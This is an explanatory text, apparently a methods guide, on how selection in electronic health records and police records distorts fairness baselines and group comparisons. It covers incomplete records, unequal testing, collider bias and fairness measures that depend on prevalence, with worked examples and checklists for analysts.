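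Rules for identifying a disease from health records can miss a patient even after a doctor has made the diagnosis. In *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data*, Conderino, Anthopolos and colleagues (2024) studied 454,612 young adults at a New York hospital system. They counted a patient as having diabetes if the record held two diagnoses, one diagnosis and two high blood-sugar results, or a prescription for a diabetes drug other than metformin or acarbose. Such rules guard against false positives, but they can miss a patient who was diagnosed at a single visit and went home with metformin, usually the first drug for type 2 diabetes. Patients who met the definition averaged 45 encounters with the hospital, compared with 14 for the rest.

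### Asking patients about access directly

Most earlier work on access to care used race or type of insurance as a proxy. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) was the first large study to measure access by asking people directly. It used All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health research programme that gathers surveys and electronic health records (EHRs) from volunteers. Of 134,513 participants, 42.9% reported trouble affording care in the past year and 34.6% had delayed it, with some reporting both. The study called the first group "cost-constrained" care, the second "delayed" care, and everyone else "standard" care. People with access problems were more likely to be young, female, Black or Hispanic.

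For each of 37 conditions, the researchers calculated the share of people who reported having it but had no record of it. This share was significantly higher among people with access problems for 29 of the conditions. For high blood pressure it was 47% versus 41%, and for depression 64% versus 60%. On average, people with access problems had no record of 2.0 of their conditions, versus 1.7 for the others. These differences are modest compared with how much was missing in both groups.

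Some of those diagnoses probably exist in other hospitals' files. In 2020, the All of Us Research Program's own task force concluded that the programme's records very likely miss a significant part of participants' care (Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*). Because the comparison also depends on patients knowing what they have, it can reveal diagnoses missing from the records but not undiagnosed disease, which may well be more common among people who put off seeing a doctor.

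Zink and colleagues then trained a model to predict from two years of records whether type 2 diabetes would appear in a participant's records over the next two years. The 52,046 participants had no earlier record of the disease. The best model had an AUC of 0.754, meaning it ranked a random case above a random non-case about 75% of the time. Sensitivity differed significantly between the access groups, but AUC did not.

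| Access to care | Sensitivity of the diabetes model |
|---|---|
| Standard | 66.4% |
| Cost-constrained | 58.2% |
| Delayed | 57.0% |

Specificity was slightly higher in the two low-access groups. Incomplete records could explain both this and the lower sensitivity, by making people look healthier and pushing more of them below the model's threshold. A second experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers added patients' self-reported conditions, sensitivity in the cost-constrained group rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, and the gaps shrank greatly or disappeared. Adding only information about who had standard care made little difference.

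Part of that gain may have another cause. The study excluded people with recorded diabetes, but not people who said they had diabetes but had no record of it. If some of the "new" cases were old ones that the hospital had only just recorded, a patient's own report of diabetes would predict them very well.

The size of the sensitivity gap is also less certain than the reported confidence intervals imply. The intervals extend less than one point either way, but only 0.6% of the sample, about 310 people, developed recorded diabetes. Even if all of them had belonged to one group, sampling error would be about 5.5 points either way.

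In *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction* (2026), a later version that appeared in *Nature Health*, Zink and colleagues acknowledge that they treated self-reports as the truth, could not verify the diabetes labels and used a sample of volunteers. The labels are the most serious problem for a fairness baseline because they come from the same incomplete records as the predictors. A person with access problems and undiagnosed diabetes is labeled as not having diabetes, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

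A model's measured performance can be better for groups with poorer access to care. In *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024) built models to identify children who had become obese, using records from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The models did better for Black children and those on Medicaid. The researchers suspect that the most informative earlier diagnoses were more common in those groups, but their sample may also be part of the reason. They kept only 4,777 of 49,694 matched pairs of children, mainly because both children in a pair needed weight and height measurements at two visits. Children whose families struggled to attend would have been less likely to be in a usable pair.

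### What a completeness filter does

Researchers often keep only patients with enough data, since a sparse record may omit a disease. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, showed that this selects sicker people. For each of 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia at three New York hospitals, they counted the days in the preceding year with a laboratory result or a medication order. They measured health by the rating that anaesthetists give every patient, which does not depend entirely on the record. They included ratings from 1 (healthy) to 4 (severe disease that constantly threatens life) and excluded the two highest, for dying and brain-dead patients, because those were rare.

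After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and other factors, patients in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. Even class 2 patients, who had only mild disease, had 1.47 times as many days with laboratory results as class 1. A quarter of the patients had no laboratory results and 54% had no medication orders, so requiring at least one laboratory result and one medication order would remove many people, mostly the healthier ones.

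Keeping only patients with enough records can distort a baseline even if the rule is the same for both groups. Suppose the clinic kept only patients with several laboratory results, and this retained 90% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones. Measured sensitivity in group A would rise from 70% to 78% with no change in the model, because the model detects severe cases more often. If doctors also order fewer tests for members of group B than for equally sick members of group A, people in B have to be sicker to be included. The two filtered groups would then differ in severity even if the original groups did not.

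*Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) applied 19 common filters, one at a time, to four datasets covering about 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a large Los Angeles hospital, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients. Requiring six years of records left only 18% of patients there. In the All of Us dataset, the filters removed similar shares of most racial groups. The filters generally removed patients with no recorded race at the highest rate, and these patients made up 60% of the whole dataset at Columbia University's medical centre.

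Which group is most likely to have adequate records can also vary by place. Lee and colleagues found that a network had to capture about 30% of a patient's encounters before its records could be used to classify common diseases and drugs acceptably well. In the study's Florida data, 28% of Black patients met that standard, compared with 25% of White patients and 17% of Hispanic patients. In the Louisiana data that the researchers used as a check, Hispanic patients were the most likely to meet it.

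Few hospitals can link their records to insurance claims, so Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients' records were complete enough. Among patients with such records, the model at first wrongly rejected 60% of Hispanic patients and 35% of White patients. After a fairness adjustment, it wrongly rejected 46% of Hispanic patients and 50% of White patients. The gap nearly closed, partly because the model rejected many more White patients whose records were complete enough.

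### Unequal testing and selective labels

Labels for many clinical models come from tests that doctors chose to order. Developers can leave out untested patients or assume that they do not have the disease. They often make this assumption because a model trained only on tested patients may not work well for other patients.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) examined the effects of unequal testing in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*. They use "disparate censorship" to mean a difference in testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" to mean a lower chance of being tested at the same level of risk. One can occur without the other. If group B has more disease but doctors test 30% of each group, there is no disparate censorship, yet at some levels of risk members of B are less likely to be tested than members of the other group.

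Unequal testing does not always make the trained model unfair. In one analysis, if two groups have the same characteristics and the same risks, undertesting one of them leaves no gap in how well the model ranks patients. If one group has riskier characteristics, undertesting that group can create a gap, but undertesting the lower-risk group does not. A gap can also arise if the same symptoms indicate different risks in the two groups. The proofs rest on strong assumptions, including that tests never err. The result about riskier characteristics also assumes that a patient's characteristics fully determine whether they have the disease.

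An analyst who monitors the model faces a further problem because the labels used to check its predictions are also incomplete. Suppose the undiagnosed members of group B did attend the clinic, but it recorded them as healthy without testing them. Suppose also that the model flags 1,000 people each year, of whom 700 have the disease and 300 are healthy members of group B.

| Group B | Year one | Year two | If doctors diagnosed every case |
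|---|---|---|---|
| Measured sensitivity | 83% | 72% | 70% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 500/1,000 = 50% | 650/1,000 = 65% | 700/1,000 = 70% |

Sensitivity and positive predictive value have moved in opposite directions for group B, even though the model has not changed. Sensitivity leaves out untested cases, but positive predictive value counts them as false alarms if the model flagged them.

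In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) looked for unequal testing in emergency departments in Boston and Ann Arbor, Michigan. They matched visits by Black and White patients on age, sex, main complaint and the urgency score a nurse assigns on arrival. Before matching, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients in Boston had a complete blood count. Among matched visits, the figures were 63.0% and 61.3%.

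White patients were also slightly more likely to have a blood culture, which doctors use to find serious infections (10.3% against 9.5% in Boston). At both hospitals, the share of patients tested for troponin, a marker of heart damage, was about 2 percentage points higher among Black patients than white patients. The study cannot show which group received the right amount of testing, but it does show that an analyst has to check each test separately, since the same hospital can test one group less for infections and more for heart attacks.

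Selective labels can shift a measure by far more than a few points. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The training patients had all undergone catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Among such patients, the models predicted who would need a stent or bypass surgery with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits without catheterisation or a stress test, 27 times the 2,437 visits with catheterisation. There, the AUCs for predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing.

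The likely reason is that patients with normal-looking ECGs usually had catheterisation only if something else had worried a doctor. Among tested patients, some normal-looking tracings therefore became signs of danger, and the models learned this association. The two sets of figures concern different outcomes, so the fall between them does not exactly measure the damage. But the different outcomes cannot fully explain the fall, because models trained on three kinds of heart attack in a separate Chinese dataset still had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 among the same untested patients.

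Schubert and colleagues did not compare demographic groups. But if a hospital began offering catheterisation to many more people in one group, it could get a much larger false alarm of the same kind as the clinic's.

Diagnostic researchers described this problem in 1983 and called it verification bias. More testing will not always solve it, because treatment can also hide an outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. For uncertain cases, it uses experts' estimates of what would have happened.

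### Questions to ask before using a dataset as a baseline

1. What event put a person in the data? It might be a visit, a test, an insurance claim or signing a consent form. Write down who could have had the disease without that event.
2. How many people in each group did every filter remove? Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend reporting group sizes before and after filtering and using only the filters a study needs.
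3. Does a negative label mean a negative test or no test? Count the two separately in each group.
4. How often did doctors test each group at similar levels of risk? Compare patients of similar age, with similar complaints and urgency, one test at a time.
5. How many visits does it take to count as a case? If the definition requires two diagnoses, check how many people in each group had only one visit.
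6. How much care happens elsewhere? Even a small sample linked to insurance claims will give an idea.
7. Whose group is unknown? In the New York data, race was missing for 24% of patients with insufficient records and 13% of those with sufficient ones. It can also arrive late, a problem that *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (2025) examines for estimates of disparities, so recent months may need recalculating.
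8. Did any of these answers change after the reference period? Look for new eligibility rules, outreach campaigns, testing guidelines and records software.

An analyst cannot answer all these questions about a dataset from the dataset alone, and so needs sources that do not depend on people reaching the service. Two useful American examples are the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews and examines about 5,000 people a year, and the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), which surveys more than 400,000 adults by telephone.

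| Outside source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Examination surveys such as NHANES | Disease that nobody has diagnosed | Small groups and local differences |
| Telephone surveys such as BRFSS | Known diagnoses, and people without a regular doctor | Undiagnosed disease |
| Insurance claims | Care at other hospitals | Uninsured people and care they pay for themselves |
| Disease and death registries | Diagnosed cases and deaths, whichever hospital was involved | Undiagnosed disease in people who are still alive |
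| Census data | The size, age and ethnic mix of the local population | Who is ill, and anyone the census missed |

Conderino and colleagues used several of these checks. They compared the number of patients from each neighbourhood with its population, and found that the hospital's records covered less than 10% of residents in some neighbourhoods and over 30% in others. They also compared their results with both surveys. Differences in diabetes between racial and ethnic groups were similar in the records and the surveys, but the link between asthma and diabetes was much stronger in the records. People with asthma had 3.01 times the odds of diabetes of people without asthma in the records, compared with 1.23 times in BRFSS, probably in part because people who visit often have more chances to have both conditions recorded. Statistical corrections lowered the records' figure to between 1.42 and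 1.79. Agreement with a survey on one question is therefore weak evidence that the same records are reliable on another.

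## Checking whether selection creates or hides a group difference

Hospital records can exaggerate the link between two diseases, as the New York records did with asthma and diabetes. Selection can distort differences between groups of patients just as badly. An analyst who finds that group B is sicker than group A, or that a model works less well for group B, needs to know whether how people got into the data could have produced the finding. Drawing a causal diagram is a quick way to check.

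### Colliders

In a causal diagram, an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. A missing arrow means that there is no direct effect, so an analyst should be ready to defend leaving one out. In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) use these diagrams to list the reasons, apart from chance, why two variables may be associated. One may cause the other. They may also share a cause. For example, people who carry matches get more lung cancer because smokers are more likely both to carry matches and to develop the disease.

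An association can also appear when two variables affect a third and the analyst looks only at people who share one value of the third. Hernán and colleagues imagine a gene variant that causes heart disease, as smoking does, but has no connection with smoking. In the whole population, people with and without the variant are equally likely to smoke. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to smoke, because something else, such as smoking, must have caused their disease. Epidemiologists call heart disease a collider because in a causal diagram the arrows from both causes meet at it. Looking only at people who take a diuretic for heart disease would have a similar effect, since taking the drug is a consequence of the collider.

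*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) gives the classic example. Two diseases that are unrelated in the population can be associated among hospital patients if both affect the chance of admission. A patient who doesn't have one of them must be in hospital for some other reason, which may well be the other disease.

Hernán and colleagues proposed keeping the term "selection bias" for biases with this structure. The structure requires only that each of the two variables under study, or a cause of it, affect the collider, directly or indirectly. For example, in a trial of an HIV drug that does not prevent AIDS, some patients drop out because of side effects and others because they are very ill. Patients who stay despite side effects are less likely to be very ill, so the drug appears to protect against AIDS. Random assignment does not prevent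 this bias, because patients drop out afterward.

Diagnosis is the collider in the clinic. In year one, being in group B made diagnosis less likely and severe disease made it more likely, so group B was falsely associated with severe disease among diagnosed cases. In year two, group membership affected diagnosis less, so the false association weakened and the monitor reported drift.

### Collider bias and unrepresentative samples

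A sample can differ from the target population without having this problem. *P2NIA* (2025) considers auditors who test a platform's model on people unlike its real users. Their estimate of the fairness gap can be right for the people tested, but it will generally be wrong for the real users.

Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) explain in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* why collider bias is worse than unrepresentative sampling alone. An effect estimated in a merely unrepresentative sample can be correct for the people in it, even if the effect differs elsewhere, but an association created by a collider is not a reliable guide to causes even within the sample.

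They illustrate this with a simplified version of British COVID-19 testing up to late April 2020, in which only frontline health workers and people ill enough to need hospital treatment get tested. Health workers enter the data with any level of symptoms, and everyone else only with severe ones. Health workers therefore appear to have milder disease, even if greater exposure to the virus makes them sicker. Limiting the claim to "people who had a test" does not make a causal conclusion valid, because being a health worker did not make anyone in that group less ill.

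Their other example uses real data. Some researchers suspected that ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, made people more susceptible to COVID-19. Among users of a British symptom-tracking app, those taking the drugs were twice as likely to report the disease, even after adjustment for age, weight, sex, diabetes and heart disease. In an earlier, smaller version of the data, the odds ratio was above four. Among users who had been tested, the drugs appeared mildly protective, but there was no clear evidence of any association.

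People who take ACE inhibitors often have conditions that put them at risk from COVID-19, so they may have been more likely to use the app. People with symptoms may also have been more likely to remember to enter data. The researchers who analysed the app found that selection could explain the whole association, though this does not prove that it did. Griffith and colleagues also point out that very ill people may have been unable to use the app. But an estimate that changes this much with the choice of participants is a strong warning sign.

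Collider bias can help a model make accurate predictions while selection stays the same. Griffith and colleagues give the example of a model trained on people tested for COVID-19 in London. The model should work well for people tested in north-east England if the same kinds of people get tests there, but less well for the general population. If the testing rules changed and the model had to score different kinds of people, its performance could really get worse.

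### Equal prevalence, unequal records

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 10% of each group have a disease. In group A, a sick person has a 0.9 chance of appearing in the records and a healthy person has a 0.5 chance. In group B, the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, because healthy people in B rarely see a doctor.

| | Sick people recorded | Healthy people recorded | Recorded prevalence |
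|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 900 × 0.5 = 450 | 90/540 = 16.7% |
| Group B | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 900 × 0.2 = 180 | 80/260 = 30.8% |

The disease looks nearly twice as common in B as in A, although the records contain fewer sick people from B. B's recorded prevalence is high because most of its healthy people are missing from the records.

The size of the distortion is easiest to calculate with odds. The odds of disease are the number of sick people divided by the number of healthy people. Selection multiplies the first number by one probability and the second by another, so in each group:

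recorded odds = true odds × (chance of being recorded if sick) / (chance of being recorded if healthy)

The last fraction is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 in B. The odds ratio is the odds in B divided by the odds in A. Its true value is 1, because the disease is equally common in both groups, but its recorded value is:

1 × (0.8/0.2) / (0.9/0.5) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.9) = 2.2

The odds ratio is correct, with a distortion of 1, when illness multiplies the chance of being recorded by the same factor in both groups. If the chances in B were 0.36 for ill people and 0.2 for healthy people, the factor would be 1.8, as in A. Recorded prevalence would then be 16.7% in both groups, which is too high, but the comparison between them would be correct even though the records would contain only 216 people from B and 540 from A.

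Illness raises the chance of being recorded by 0.4 in A. If it also raised the chance by 0.4 in B, from 0.2 to 0.6, the recorded odds ratio would still be 1.7, so it is not enough for illness to add the same amount in both groups.

The same distortion can hide a real difference. If the true prevalence were 10% in A and 4.8% in B, recorded prevalence would be 16.7% in both. It can also look like change over time. If the chances of being recorded in B rose to match those in A, the odds ratio in the original example would fall from 2.2 to 1.0 without any change in people's health. This distortion affects some measures of a model's performance more than others.

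### How large the bias usually is

A factor of 2.2 is large compared with most estimates of collider bias. *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) describes a long-running debate about how much this bias matters in practice. If the two variables under study are linked to the collider only through their causes, the bias is typically under 5%, though it can reach 10–25% if some of the variables are very common or change the strength of each other's effects. If both variables affect the collider directly, the bias can be as large as the bias from a shared cause.

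Collider bias can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Epidemiologists have proposed that it explains why smoking in pregnancy seems to protect low-birthweight babies from death. Smoking is one cause of low birthweight, and babies who are small for other reasons may have more dangerous problems.

*Exploring the impact of selection bias in observational studies of COVID-19* (Millard, Fernández-Sanlés and colleagues, 2022) used simulations based on two British studies to measure selection bias. One followed young adults born in south-west England, and the other, UK Biobank, followed middle-aged and older volunteers. Only 2,966 of 14,849 people in the first study and 4,869 of 421,037 in the second had data on whether they had caught COVID-19.

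In one set of simulations, body mass index (BMI) had no effect on infection, so the true odds ratio was 1. The estimates were correct when BMI and infection each multiplied the chance of having data and neither changed the other's effect. When the researchers added an interaction of a size they considered plausible, the average estimate was 1.05 for the young adults and 0.85 for UK Biobank. The UK Biobank simulation multiplied the effect of infection on the chance of having data by 0.85 for each standard deviation of BMI, and the formula for the odds ratio shows that this changes the estimate by the same factor.

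Even with a bias of this size, the 95% confidence interval contained the true value in only 3% of the simulated datasets in the plausible UK Biobank scenario, compared with 85% for the smaller study. A larger dataset narrows the interval without moving it closer to the true value.

Counting everyone without a test as uninfected did not reliably help. In the same scenarios, it improved the UK Biobank estimate from 0.85 to 1.03 but slightly worsened the estimate from the study of young adults, from 1.05 to 1.06. Selection also differed between the studies. Better-educated people were more likely to have COVID-19 data in the study of young adults but less likely in UK Biobank, so an analyst cannot safely borrow a correction from another dataset.

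A distortion of 2.2 means that illness multiplies the chance of being recorded by a factor 2.2 times as large in one group as in the other. Most groups probably do not differ that much, but an analyst should not assume that the bias is small where one group has much poorer access to routine care.

### How police records can hide discrimination

Many researchers have used police records to study whether officers treat minority civilians more harshly than white ones. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, point out that these records cover only people officers chose to stop. If race affects that choice, the people stopped in each group are not comparable.

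Suppose officers see 100 assaults and 300 cases of jaywalking by minority civilians, and the same numbers by white civilians. They stop everyone who commits an assault. They also stop every minority jaywalker, but no white jaywalkers. After a stop, they use force in 40% of assault cases and 10% of jaywalking cases, regardless of race.

| | People seen | People stopped | Uses of force | Force per stop | Force per person seen |
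|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 400 | 400 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| White | 400 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 10% |

Minority civilians experience force 1.75 times as often as white civilians for the same behaviour, but officers appear to treat white civilians much more harshly when only stops are counted.

A record of the offence would help here, but real encounters involve more than the offence. An officer's suspicion or sense of threat can lead to both a stop and the use of force, and police databases don't capture either feeling well. In the diagram, race and suspicion both lead to the stop, making it a collider, and suspicion also leads to force.

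Knox and colleagues show that comparing stopped people understates discrimination whenever officers make any discriminatory stops, provided that four assumptions hold:

- Officers report all uses of force.
- Officers never stop white people in circumstances where they would ignore minority civilians.
- Force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only minority civilians.
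- After adjustment for recorded facts such as place and time, officers meet both groups in similar circumstances.

They call the last assumption strong, and nobody can test it without data on people whom officers did not stop.

Their correction for stopped minority civilians takes the simple difference in force per stop and adds the product of two rates, the share of minority stops that were discriminatory and the rate of force among stopped white civilians. In the example, 300 of the 400 minority stops were discriminatory, so the corrected difference is 17.5 − 40 + 0.75 × 40 = 7.5 percentage points. This matches the true difference between 17.5% and 10%.

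Knox and colleagues applied their method to about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York from 2003 to 2013. Assuming that race did not affect who was stopped, they estimated that racial bias led officers to handcuff 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians. Correcting for bias in the stops raised the estimate to about 56,000. It also raised the estimated share of uses of force against these groups that were discriminatory from 10% to 39%. The corrected figures depend on the share of stops that were discriminatory, which Knox and colleagues had to take from earlier research because the police records are compatible with almost any value.

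### The dispute over subset ignorability

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) replied that selection does not necessarily invalidate a study of a later decision. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads the files of people the police have arrested and decides whom to charge. The police may have discriminated in those arrests. But the prosecutor learns a person's race only after the arrest, so an analyst can still ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the file had given a different race.

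To answer this from records, the analyst needs a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability:

Y(z) ⫫ Z | X, M = 1

Here M = 1 means the police arrested the person, X is the recorded information about the case, and Z is the person's race as the prosecutor perceives it. Y(z) is the decision the prosecutor would make if that perceived race were z. The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of". Among arrested people with the same recorded information, the decisions the prosecutor would make under either perceived race must be unrelated to the race actually perceived. This holds if X includes everything else that influenced the prosecutor. The analyst also needs comparable cases from both groups.

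Gaebler and colleagues tested the idea in simulations with varying amounts of discrimination by police and prosecutors. When the data included the arresting officer's report, estimates of the prosecutor's discrimination were correct on average, no matter how biased the arrests were. Without the report, the estimates were too low in every setting, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 30% of the time. In real data from a large American county, prosecutors charged 51% of Black arrestees and 50% of white arrestees. After adjustment, the rate for Black arrestees was 0.8 percentage points lower than the rate for white arrestees, a difference that could be due to chance.

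Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) answered earlier drafts of this argument in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. They showed that when officers discriminate in stops, subset ignorability requires separate sources of bias to cancel exactly. For example, if officers never single out white civilians for stops, they would have to be just as likely to use force on jaywalkers as on people who commit assault for subset ignorability to hold. Knox and colleagues also conceded that they had sometimes imprecisely called their own assumptions "necessary". Other assumptions could also give an answer, but Knox and colleagues did not consider those credible for police stops.

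The two sides are partly answering different questions. In the jaywalking example, officers do not discriminate after a stop, and an analyst who knew the offences could find this by looking at the assault cases. But officers discriminate over the whole encounter, because the only jaywalkers they stop are minority ones. The records also differ, since a case file can contain nearly everything a prosecutor knew, while an officer who stops someone and then uses force acts partly on unrecorded impressions. In the later version of their paper, Gaebler and colleagues accept that police force is a difficult case. Knox and colleagues have the better argument about police force, but their objection is much weaker for prosecutors whose files are complete.

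Like the prosecutor, a predictive model uses only recorded inputs, so an analyst can use selected patients to test whether it would score a patient differently if only the recorded group changed. This test is not enough to determine the fairness gap, which also depends on the patients' outcomes and on which patients are in the data.

### Using outside data on who could have been selected

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, proposed measuring discrimination with a causal risk ratio. This is the risk of force for people the police see if they are minority civilians, divided by the risk if they are white. It can be calculated as:

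causal risk ratio = (force per minority stop / force per white stop) × (odds that a stopped person is from the minority / odds that a person seen by police is from the minority)

In the jaywalking example, the first fraction is 17.5/40 = 0.4375. The odds are 400/100 = 4 among people stopped and 400/400 = 1 among people seen. Multiplying 0.4375 by the ratio of these odds, 4, gives the correct answer, 1.75. The method does not assume that officers never single out white civilians, or that force is more likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone. It requires an outside estimate of whom the police see.

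In the New York data, the simple ratio of force per stop was 1.29 for Black compared with white civilians. The causal risk ratio was 13.6 when Zhao and colleagues used a general population survey for the outside estimate, and 32.3 when they used a national survey about contact with the police. Neither survey counts the people police see. The first covered the wider metropolitan area, and the second had no information on where people lived. Census figures for individual precincts can also miss them. The Central Park precinct had only 25 residents, so most people the police see there must live elsewhere.

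As in the *Hazelwood* case, the answer depends heavily on the comparison population. The main estimates also do not adjust for place or behaviour. The evidence that comparing only stopped people understates the disparity is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the disparity's size.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the average effect of race among people already stopped can have the wrong sign, making it look as if minority civilians face less force even when officers discriminate against them in both stops and the use of force. Even a correct estimate for the people in the records can therefore be misleading about everyone the police see.

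### Checking a fairness baseline

An analyst can check a baseline for these problems as follows:

1. Draw the group, the outcome, the model's prediction and the main causes of the outcome, such as the severity of disease. Add an arrow wherever one could affect another. An arrow from group to clinic attendance can stand for cost, distance and how staff treat people.
2. Mark every restriction on the data with a box. Include eligibility, attendance, testing, consent, completeness filters and the removal of people whose group is unknown. Also box any variable used for statistical adjustment, because adjusting for a collider can create the same bias as restricting the data by it.
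3. Follow the arrows backwards from each box. If the group and the outcome, or causes of them, both lead to it, the restriction can create or hide a difference. *Addressing Selection and Confounding Biases in Dental Claims Data* gives an example from insurance claims. To be in the database, people needed both dental insurance, which provided the records of gum treatment, and medical insurance, which provided the records of diabetes. Selection could therefore distort the association between gum treatment and diabetes.
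4. Look for a recorded variable that explains the false association, such as severity in the clinic. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* provides rules for choosing such variables and for working out which population the result applies to.
5. Estimate how large the distortion could be. A standard causal diagram does not show whether illness multiplies the chance of being recorded by the same factor in each group, so look for outside data on this. If there are none, try a range of plausible values, as Millard and colleagues did in their simulations.
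6. Repeat the check for each later period. If outreach or a new testing policy has changed how strongly anything affects selection, the measured gap can change even if the model has not.

For the Veterans Affairs readmission model, one boxed variable is having surgery in a VA hospital. Race is linked to this variable, at least among veterans who also had private Medicare Advantage plans. If a veteran's health also affects the choice of hospital, the variable is a collider. The VA's surgical records cannot show whether it does, because they leave out operations elsewhere, but an analyst could use linked insurance claims to compare the health of veterans who had surgery in VA hospitals with that of veterans who had it elsewhere. Returning to a VA hospital after surgery needs a second box, because the VA's data miss readmissions to private hospitals.

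## Choosing fairness measures that hold up under selection

In the example of equal prevalence, 10% of each group had the disease, but the records showed 16.7% in group A and 30.8% in group B. Some performance measures depend directly on how common the outcome is in the data, so they would show a gap between these groups even if the model worked equally well for both.

### Measures that depend on prevalence

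Write π for prevalence, the share of people who have the outcome, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Ill people make up a share π of a group, and the model flags a fraction TPR of them. Healthy people make up the remaining 1 − π, and the model flags a fraction FPR of them. Adding the two gives the flag rate, the share of the whole group that the model flags:

flag rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR = FPR + π(TPR − FPR)

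Dividing the flagged ill people by everyone flagged gives positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR]

If a model with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill, it flags 80 of the ill people and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. The flag rate is 17% and the predictive value is 80/170, or 47%. If prevalence doubles to 20%, the model flags 160 of 200 ill people and 80 of 800 healthy ones. The flag rate rises to 24% and the predictive value to 67%, although the model is no better at telling ill people from healthy ones.

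The flag rate changes linearly with prevalence, here by 0.7 percentage points for every point of prevalence. Predictive value follows a curve that is steepest when the outcome is rare. Accuracy also depends on prevalence, but it changes little when sensitivity and specificity are similar, falling from 89% to 88% in this example.

Applying the same model to the recorded patients in groups A and B gives these results:

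| | Everyone, in either group | Group A's records | Group B's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 16.7% | 30.8% |
| Sensitivity (TPR) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Flag rate | 17% | 21.7% | 31.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 61.5% | 78.0% |

In the records, the groups differ by 9.9 points in flag rate and 16.5 points in predictive value, although both true gaps are zero. If outreach later gave members of B the same chances of being recorded that members of A have, both recorded gaps would vanish and a monitor would report fairness drift. The gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate would stay at zero, as long as recorded ill people resemble unrecorded ill people and recorded healthy people resemble unrecorded healthy people.

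### When only prevalence changes

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies what happens when prevalence changes by different amounts in different groups and nothing else changes. It assumes that P(X | Y, A) stays fixed while P(Y | A) may change, where X is the predictors, Y is the outcome and A is the group. For example, ill women today have the same distribution of symptoms and test results as ill women in the reference period, and the same holds for healthy women, ill men and healthy men.

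A fixed model calculates its scores from the predictors, and sometimes the group. If selection does not change the distribution of predictors among ill people or among healthy people in each group, their score distributions do not change either. Sensitivity, false positive rate and AUC then stay constant in each group, so a model that satisfied equalised odds at launch still does. Differences between groups in flag rates and predictive values can still grow.

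Asiaee and Aryan also proved that a useful model will rarely keep equal flag rates, a standard called demographic parity, through such a change. The two flag rates stay equal only if

(change in π_A) × (TPR_A − FPR_A) = (change in π_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

If the model separates ill from healthy people equally well in both groups, prevalence has to change by the same number of points in each.

In their experiments on artificial data, the combined gap in true and false positive rates stayed near 0.03, while the gap in flag rates ranged from almost zero to more than 0.2. They built the data to satisfy their assumption, so the results confirm the algebra but do not show how often real drift satisfies that assumption. Another experiment shows that correcting a gap in flag rates can widen the gap in error rates. Prevalence rose from 30% to 50% in one group and fell from 50% to 30% in the other,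 which alone produced a 10.6-point gap in flag rates. Adjusting each group's threshold reduced this gap to 2.0 points but raised the combined gap in true and false positive rates from 0.029 to about 0.15.

### When the severity of cases changes too

The assumption fails at the clinic, because group B's diagnosed cases became milder on average and measured sensitivity fell. Medical researchers call this kind of variation the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases vary by degree and that tests mostly err near the cut-off. A population with many borderline people therefore produces more errors.

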